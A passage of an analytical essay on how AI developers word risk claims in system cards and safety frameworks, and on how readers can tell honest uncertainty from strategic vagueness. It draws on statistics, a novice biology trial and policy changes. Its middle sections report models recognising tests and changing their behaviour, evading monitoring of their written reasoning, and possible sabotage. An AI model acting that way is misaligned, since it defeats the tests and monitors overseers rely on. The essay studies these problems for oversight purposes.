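# Telling honest uncertainty from strategic vagueness in frontier AI safety disclosures

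## What AI developers disclose about risk and why a statement can be vague

When an AI company releases a major new model, it usually publishes a long document, which most companies call a system card and some call a model card. The document describes what the model can do, which safety tests the company's staff ran and which safeguards they added. The company writes most of the text, sometimes with a passage from an outside tester. The readers are business customers, insurers, investors, policymakers, and the researchers and journalists who comment on each release, all of whom must judge the model without being able to inspect it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such outsiders are affected by AI systems but have little ability to scrutinise them.

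The sentences that matter most to these readers are often hedged. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a notice posted on 7 August about an unreleased model, includes the words "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This is a rule-out statement, in which a developer states that it can or cannot exclude a dangerous capability. OpenAI's staff may have been unsure, or may only have written as if they were. People who study AI disclosures disagree about whether an outsider can tell which.

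A system card makes sense only alongside the developer's safety framework, in which the developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework, and a California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to have one. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Nine of the twelve include capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

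OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits to sufficiently reducing the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches High, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. To check whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as break into a simulated network.

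### From a test to a published sentence

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) covers a model that has long been superseded, but it explains more fully than most how a developer gets from a threat to a published statement about risk. OpenAI's staff first looked at past cyber incidents that had done severe harm and found that each had required skill in three things: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. The framework's definition of High follows the same lines. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

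In the capture-the-flag tests, the model has to break into software to retrieve a hidden string. In CVE-Bench, it has to find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, and in Cyber Range, it has to carry out a multi-step attack on an emulated network. OpenAI listed weaknesses in all three: the capture-the-flag tests follow pre-scripted attack paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the emulated network lacked the defences and monitoring that might disrupt a real intruder.

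The model passed six of the nine Cyber Range scenarios, partly solved another and failed the most sophisticated one. OpenAI reported no result for the remaining one. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran its own challenges, and the model solved 17 of 18 easy ones, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones.

The next step, comparing the scores with the threshold, relies more on judgment than arithmetic. OpenAI wrote that the puzzle and CVE-Bench results did not reach "our threshold for potentially High cyber capability", but it gave no number for that threshold in the accompanying text. It also wrote that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. A poor score could therefore rule out a High rating, but even excellent scores could not establish one on their own.

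That task fell to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework. After reviewing the evidence as a whole, the group recommended against classifying the model as High. It also asked for harder cyber tests and more care to ensure that outside testers draw out a model's full capabilities. The card's introduction gives the outcome in a single sentence, which states that the model is "very capable in the cybersecurity domain but does not reach High capability".

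The final wording leaves out a good deal. For example, Irregular's testers had too little time to experiment much with compaction, the technique that lets this model keep working past its usual memory limit, so their scores may understate what it can do. OpenAI disclosed this several pages later. Vagueness can come from the choice of tests, the effort put into them, the definition of the threshold or the final wording, and a reader who has only the final wording cannot tell which of these caused it.

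Developers sometimes openly make a decision that the evidence does not settle. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but treated the model as High as a precaution. It used the same formula in 2026 for the cyber abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex, whose card became a matter of dispute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has similar wording: "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities". "Treat as" describes a decision about safeguards and leaves open whether the model has the capabilities. Developers can choose to be more direct. OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.6 models "do not reach" Critical in cybersecurity, and described what they had failed to do in testing.

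Anthropic has partly moved away from yes-or-no answers. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of an earlier Claude card, the version of its framework that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. It also introduced regular risk reports that cover all the company's models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, calls one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely", while some of its supporting claims go only as far as "somewhat unlikely". These graded terms are more informative than "cannot rule out", but they are also hard to prove wrong, since an event described as unlikely can happen without making the description false.

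### Why a sentence might be vague

A developer might write that it cannot rule out that its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Several quite different sequences of events could have led to that statement.

The developer may have run a proper trial with novices and got a mixed result. This is honest uncertainty, because the vagueness matches what the developer knows after a reasonable effort to find out. If the developer had the money, staff and time for such a trial but decided against it, this is avoided knowledge. The sentence is still true, since the staff don't know what the trial would have shown. Nobody at the company is lying, so avoided knowledge has to be detected by looking for an earlier decision not to test, rather than by questioning staff about their beliefs.

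In a worse case, the trial showed clear and substantial help, and the staff know this but wrote "cannot rule out" because a plain statement would bring a delay, a lawsuit or bad press. This is strategic vagueness, which means the developer chose wording less precise than its knowledge because precision would harm its interests.

A developer may also use the same words when it is justified in withholding details. It may know exactly which laboratory step the model makes easier but leave it out because naming it would help an attacker. It may also be protecting legitimate secrets, such as details of unreleased products. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details are "legitimately confidential", but they also warn that public information rarely lets outsiders see whether a company "softened or withheld" a negative finding. These points are in tension because a company can use any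 good reason for confidentiality as cover for hiding such a finding.

Motivated belief is hard to classify among these. Here the trial result was ambiguous, the people reading it had a launch planned, and they sincerely came to believe the convenient interpretation. They withheld nothing, but a group with no stake in the launch might have interpreted the same numbers differently. This can happen at any step that depends on judgement, and comparing a result with a threshold depends almost entirely on judgement.

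A statement can also be vague for more than one reason. A developer may be honestly unsure how much a model helps an attacker and also withhold what it knows about the one task where it is sure.

### Wording from the newest cards

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the biology results. In two research exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic called the model "poorly calibrated with regard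 to novelty". It decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. The missing cut-off could reflect honest uncertainty, because nobody has an agreed scale for converting a feasibility score into a level of danger. It could be justified withholding, if describing a CB-2 result would reveal which obstacles still stop an attacker. It could also be strategic vagueness, because a developer that publishes no cut-off never has to concede that a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz sums up the process as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," and motivated belief could easily influence a process like that.

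The card includes a passage by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, on whether Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research. METR (2026) wrote, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely". It based this judgement on API access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It dated its observations 23 September, before it finished a later assessment that drew on much more internal information. Uncertainty seems natural for a tester in that position. But Anthropic decided how much METR saw at that stage, possibly for good reasons of secrecy, and could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

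Mowshowitz also objects most strongly on this point. By his account, METR's later assessment found that AI research inside Anthropic had accelerated by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3, and he rejects Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the relevant threshold. In September Anthropic had written of Opus 5.5 that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Honest people can disagree about whether an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 shows a 2× acceleration, but people with a stake in the answer will tend to favor the reading that suits them.

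A different complaint concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. This is avoided knowledge if Anthropic could have measured the effect and did not, but honest uncertainty if no reliable method exists yet. Anthropic might also have an estimate that it chose not to publish.

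The table of contents in OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), lists the tests for High biological capability separately from those for Critical, which helps readers connect evidence with decisions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's plainly stated decisions that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for AI self-improvement. He gives OpenAI credit "for admitting this rather than dodging".

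The card's list of highlights is worded more loosely. OpenAI wrote there that the model is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning "in some tests". The results may have varied, or the word "some" may make a broad problem sound narrow. The wording may also be brief only because it is in a summary, since a later part of the card deals with monitoring. OpenAI also wrote that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, which means training a rival model on the outputs of this one. Justified withholding is the obvious explanation for the lack of detail, because describing the protections would help people get round them, but leaving out the detail would be just as convenient for OpenAI if the improvement were small.

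OpenAI reached the conclusion in its August notice about critical cyber capabilities after a few days of testing. In September, it reported that the same model, by then named GPT-6 Astra, did meet the Critical threshold. The staff may not have known this in August, or they may already have been fairly sure and either wanted time to prepare or held back details of what the model could attack.

Google DeepMind judges its Gemini models, up to the current Gemini 4, against loosely worded risk thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* excerpts a version of the company's framework in which a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in "reference scenarios", to add "expected harm at severe scale". Publishing the scenarios in full could amount to publishing attack plans. Expected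 harm is also very hard to estimate, so the phrase may be as exact as anyone could honestly make it. But this wording leaves Google DeepMind a lot of freedom to decide whether a given model has reached the threshold.

### What would count as evidence

None of these quotations settles anything by itself, because each fits more than one reason. The useful question is narrower: which observable facts are more likely under one reason than under another? Probability theory gives it an exact form. For a fact F and two candidate reasons, say strategic vagueness and honest uncertainty,

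odds after learning F = odds before × P(F if strategic) ÷ P(F if honest)

If a reader initially considers honest uncertainty and strategic vagueness equally likely, and F appears three times as often when developers are being strategic, then seeing F raises the odds of strategic vagueness to three to one, or 75%. If F is equally common in both cases, the odds don't change. A hedging word such as "uncertain" is therefore almost no evidence, since honest and strategic writers both use it. The September announcement about GPT-6 Astra is also weak evidence, because OpenAI would have given a firm classification whether its staff learned the answer in those weeks or had known it all along. The date when staff received the decisive test results would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders seldom see such records.

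Company reporting is a useful comparison because it has had the same problem for much longer. Listed companies must describe dangers to their business and possible losses from things like pending lawsuits. Their managers know more than the readers do, and researchers can compare years of these statements with what happened next. But accountants eventually record a financial loss, whereas many of the dangers in a system card never materialise, and then nobody finds out whether the warning was too weak or too strong.

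## The case that developers often do not know

Many people who test frontier models think developers usually hedge because nobody knows the answer. In their view, the tools for measuring dangerous abilities are immature, so a firm statement would misreport the evidence. Anthropic (2026) said so when it published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February: "The science of model evaluation isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers." The company had found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but its staff could not tell whether the models had crossed it.

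In the same month, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

Developers have an interest in saying that nobody could know, so hedging by outsiders is better evidence that the uncertainty is real. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and had no product to launch. It was firm where it had good tests, calling the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", and hedged only on full automation of AI research. Anthropic's right to edit the text weakens this evidence a little, but the pattern is what one would expect if there really is too little evidence to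 settle the question of full automation.

### Why ruling a danger out is harder than ruling it in

One recorded break-in is enough to show that a model can break into a certain kind of network. Showing that it cannot is harder, because the tester has to allow for every prompt, tool and level of skill a real attacker might bring, including tools nobody has built yet.

Developers used to be able to rule out danger from a low score, because a model that did worse than biologists on biology questions probably could not help an amateur much. A senior author of a laboratory trial described below, writing for METR (2026), recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Once models beat the experts, the tests were saturated. Harmless and dangerous models would both pass, so a pass is very weak evidence that a model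 is dangerous. Developers can write harder tests, but these become saturated too. OpenAI had two scenarios in its Cyber Range in April 2025, five in August and nine in November, by which time it had also stopped reporting results on school- and college-level hacking puzzles.

Many tests also cover only part of a dangerous task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, except on a long virology exercise, where they scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. The researchers suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, which left nothing to search for. The measured benefit therefore depended heavily on which tasks the test included, and none of them involved keeping cells alive in a laboratory.

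Weak elicitation, or failing to draw out everything a model can do, also lowers scores. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every prompt in one of OpenAI's sets of questions about biological threats, which shows how well its safety training worked but doesn't measure what it knew. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge it scored 77%, just under the experts' 80%, but it would have beaten them if OpenAI had counted refusals as correct answers. On Irregular's hacking challenges, it solved nine of the 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, whereas the older GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. Yet OpenAI called the newer model the most cyber-capable it had deployed. The newer model may have been slightly worse at those challenges, or Irregular's testers, who were short of time, may have drawn out less of its ability.

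The newest difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than its staff believed. In November it reported the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

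cheema explains how Anthropic got this number. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review each audit transcript, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's suspicion to a concrete choice it made. By cheema's account, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its audit results will look too good by an unknown amount. Asking the model to think aloud may not help either. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

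### What a clean run of tests can prove

Even a perfect test leaves some doubt, and the amount can be calculated. Suppose testers run a model 300 times, with each trial independent of the others, and never see the dangerous behaviour. If the true rate of that behaviour is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

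(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. For 300 trials, the formula gives a ceiling of about 1%. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would still pass all 300 trials about one time in twenty.

| Trials with no dangerous outcome | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
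| 300,000 | 0.001%, or one in 100,000 |

A developer that wanted to claim a failure rate below one in 100,000 would need about 300,000 trials without a single failure. If one failure turned up, it would need about 474,000 in total. For a product with ten million relevant requests a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 100,000 failures a day, compared with 100 at a rate of one in 100,000.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of ability, where the dangerous outcome is success. Irregular found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved none of six hard challenges. If those six were a random sample of hard challenges, the model's true success rate could still have been as high as 39%. At that rate, an attacker using the model against five such targets would have had a better than 90% chance of breaking into at least one.

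The formula also assumes independent trials under realistic conditions, and the ceiling it gives is too low when either assumption fails. If the 300 trials are 30 repeats of ten scenarios, and each scenario comes out the same way every time, the testers effectively have ten trials and a ceiling of 26%. If 43% of the trials were worthless because the model suspected a test, 171 would remain and the ceiling would rise to about 1.7%. That would be tolerable if testers knew which trials to discard, but if the model recognised every test, they would have no evidence about real use.

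### The ASL-3 decision and the trial that followed

Anthropic ran into this problem in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its framework at the time had a threshold for models able to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Anthropic put it in a report on its safeguards. Models past this threshold needed a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, and so did models that Anthropic had not yet determined were far enough below it.

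Opus 4 clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the tasks Anthropic used as stand-ins for weapons work. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" as it had been for every previous model. It therefore switched on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic said these included classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so that copying a model would take a thief a long time.

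The question was still open nine months later. In February 2026 Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the work on version 3.0 of the framework, wrote that the company lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite significant effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial. Anthropic also said that it had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" and that the results were ambiguous.

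Neither named the trial. The best match is the one in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), although Karnofsky called the results forthcoming and this paper is dated six days before his post. The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so refusals were less likely to hide what they could do.

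Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

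Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, and finished that task about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

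The trial was too small to answer its main question because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There are also signs of weak elicitation. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

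So the result lowers the estimate of risk without ruling much out. It is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about experts, novices who are good at using AI, or the far stronger models of late 2026.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic found itself in a "grey zone", where a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but cannot yet convince people outside the company that it is high. He writes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line between low and high risk. Under the original plan, a model that crossed a threshold would trigger stricter safeguards and also give Anthropic the evidence to press governments and rivals to act. In practice, the doubt about whether the risk was low justified the safeguards but was too weak as evidence to persuade anyone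 else.

The trial's pooled estimate doesn't support calling the risk either low or high. A developer would have to rule out, say, a doubling of novices' success to call the risk low, and would at least have to rule out no effect to call it high. The estimate's range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both possibilities.

A larger trial would narrow the range. At the success rates Active Site saw, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need roughly 900 participants, about six times as many as in this trial, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But developers would keep releasing new models in the meantime. They launched four new frontier models while this trial was running, and Anthropic says it remains in doubt because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends.

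Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic should drop its implied promise to pause unilaterally if it could not show that a model was safe. He expects companies to spend a long time in the grey zone, and thinks a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm. He had been pressing for this change, and his case for it depended on the grey zone being wide. That doesn't make him wrong, and the trial supports him on the facts.

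Anthropic is partly responsible for the width, however. Its threshold was whether a model could "significantly assist" a novice, and the definition attached no number to "significantly", so no trial of any size could settle the question. If Anthropic had defined it in advance as a tripling of success rates on tasks like these, the pooled estimate would have counted as an answer for novices using mid-2025 models, because its range stays below three.

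### What honest uncertainty should look like

If honest uncertainty lies behind a vague sentence, the developer should be able to add several things to it.

A developer that is honestly uncertain should be able to name the missing measurement, because people who have tried to answer a question know where they got stuck. It might write, "We have no laboratory trial with novices, and our written tests no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones." Readers can see from this what would have to happen next, whereas they learn very little from "We cannot rule out help to novices."

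A developer that is really torn between two answers should also be able to say which result would change its conclusion, because it would expect some findings to favour one answer. METR did this in its 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI included in the model's system card. METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It argued that even the ability to do 20-hour tasks would not be enough to create the dangers it was studying, and that models were unlikely to reach that level within six months. The estimate was very uncertain, but anyone could later check the forecast.

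Forecasters can do the same for biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. A developer could put a figure like that in its framework before running the trial.

Finally, the uncertainty should narrow as testing grows. Going from 300 clean trials to 3,000 lowers the ceiling from 1% to 0.1%, and a developer that has run them should make a more precise statement. After the Forecasting Research Institute showed its forecasters the trial's results and one another's estimates, their forecasts of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range. A new model can increase the uncertainty again, so it is fair to compare only statements about the same model. If a developer describes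 last year's model in the same words after another year of testing, either it learned nothing from the tests or it is not reporting what it learned.

Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement does fairly well by these standards. Anthropic said that more detailed study was needed, but it did rule out the need for ASL-3 protections on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and for ASL-4 protections on Opus 4. It also said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold, but it did not say what result would lead to that conclusion.

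Some signs of honest uncertainty are easy to fake, since any developer can name a missing measurement. Committing in advance to a number is riskier, because the next test may produce that number.

### Who decides which tests to run

The obvious objection is that developers choose which tests to fund, and a company that expects bad news has a reason to avoid finding out.

Developers often do not know partly because the tests are hard to run. The trial author writing for METR says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, whereas the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. The author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. Some of the most important questions, such as how much AI helps a team of experts design a new weapon, need even harder studies, because experts are difficult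 to recruit and there is no settled measure of success.

Developers have also paid for tests that could have embarrassed them. Anthropic says it supported a wet-lab trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues registered their design in advance and say that the funders were consulted but had no authority over it. However, a Forum representative sat on the advisory board that authorised publication, so the Forum was less independent of the result than an outsider would like.

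But these replies do not excuse every gap. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models, and METR's author thinks it should have happened earlier. Developers are also partly responsible for the shortage of time, because they set the release dates. The author proposes a separate series of trials about twice a year, each covering several models, funded jointly by companies or run by government institutes. Releases would then not have to wait for a trial, provided that the developer could still tighten safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do for a model whose weights anyone can download.

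In the first weeks after a model's release, a developer's claim not to know something about it is easy to believe and is usually weak evidence of bad faith. The claim is harder to believe when a measurement is still missing several releases later, others have shown how to make it and what it costs, and the developer does not explain why it has not tried.

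## The case that vagueness serves developers

When a developer declares that a model has crossed a threshold, it faces consequences such as extra safeguards, a delay or bad press. The same developer decides whether the model has crossed. Critics of the AI companies think this arrangement explains much of the hedging in system cards. If a threshold has no number attached, the company can interpret almost any test result as falling below it, and outsiders will find it very hard to show that the interpretation is wrong.

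Some of the best evidence of the pressure on developers comes from inside Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote that before version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, he saw "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

Under the old policy, as people at Anthropic understood it, the company would have to protect its models from state-backed hackers once they reached either of two higher thresholds, CBRN-4 for weapons or AI R&D-5 for AI research. Its leaders thought models could well reach one within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. So anyone at Anthropic who concluded that a model had reached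 either threshold was in effect recommending that the company drop out of the race, which Karnofsky thought would have done the public little good.

Karnofsky also wrote, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls". This denial deserves less weight than his account of distorting pressure. He had been arguing for the new policy for about a year, and the account helped his case, but anyone can work out the pressure from the terms of the old policy. The denial is much harder to check, because a person who had sincerely come to believe the convenient reading would say the same thing.

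By his account, the pressure varied between thresholds. He thinks the ASL-3 protections were a useful goal because they were difficult but achievable, and Anthropic activated them for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. If the burden of safeguards drives vagueness, developers would probably be fairly candid about thresholds whose safeguards they can manage and evasive about the rest.

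### Making candour cheaper

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, partly to remove this pressure. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the changes. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It dropped the commitment to pause and moved protection against theft by states to the recommendations. In return, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public Roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

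Under the old policy, Anthropic's staff had to argue either that a model was below a threshold or that the company had met the required standard of protection. If neither was true, the policy implied a pause. In a Risk Report, they only have to describe the level of risk, so they can say it is high without triggering a pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier.

Williams and Freund doubt that candour of this kind will have much effect. They expect that reporting an unacceptable risk and releasing the model anyway would provoke a much weaker public reaction than a pause. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a model meets a very high capability threshold and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They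 had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher: "From this point, there are no commitments, only statements of intent." He credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break a promise, but argues that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes in the same post that early statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgement. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

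Painter's worry applies to vagueness. Crossing a threshold used to have a public consequence, so outsiders could ask whether a developer had crossed it. A Risk Report may be franker, but readers have less to check it against.

It is also hard to test whether the change worked, because Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI research at the same time. Below AI R&D-5, the old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 has a single threshold, which is how Anthropic had previously measured AI R&D-5: a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold, and Mowshowitz thought the decision was wrong. But under version 3.0, crossing the threshold only requires Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in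 its Roadmap. If those terms still applied in November, fear of a forced pause cannot explain the decision, although fear of bad publicity might.

### What the frameworks commit developers to

Other companies also avoid firm commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework, in the version before 3.0, scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers marked "we may consider" lower than "we will", because outsiders can't use a framework to scrutinise a company's plans if the company has not committed to any.

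The low totals are less damning than they look. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They judged only what companies had written, so a company with good practices but a document with little detail would score badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped the Emirati company G42, which came third, write its framework.

Scores on the individual criteria show more clearly where companies avoid commitments. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the risk levels that should trigger action. None scored above 10% for setting measurable safeguard targets, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass the safeguards. All twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere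 with what outside evaluators report.

Some of this could be honest uncertainty, and the study contains a rough way to separate that from strategic vagueness. Stelling and colleagues worked out what a company would score if it copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Such a company would score only 28% on risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is tolerable and how to measure it, against a median of 17%. No company does this well, as one would expect if none of them knows how. On governance, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. A developer doesn't need better science to name the person who can veto a launch, so immature measurement is a poor excuse for vagueness here. The developer has that information, though it may simply not have bothered to write it down.

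Google DeepMind made two parts of its framework less specific between version 2.0 (February 2025) and version 3.0 (September 2025). The threshold for AI research had referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers instead to "historical rates" and gives no number. The staff may have decided that 2x was the wrong figure, and acceleration is hard to measure. But the company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Uncertainty doesn't explain that change, because the company knew which councils it had, though a reorganisation might. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment when the company publishes no reason for the change. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review of the subsequent version, found it better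 overall but still dependent on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

OpenAI quantified a comparable threshold for AI self-improvement as a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The number may be wrong, but it shows that a developer can specify one.

### Three disputes about broken or bent rules

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), Gallagher sets out the group's main complaints, one about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and the others about Google, xAI and Anthropic.

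On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends more computation on a problem. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's framework requires new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google published detailed notes on how it had measured the benchmark scores, including which rival results it had left out and why (Google, 2026). A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing safety evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and said they had shown the update to be safe.

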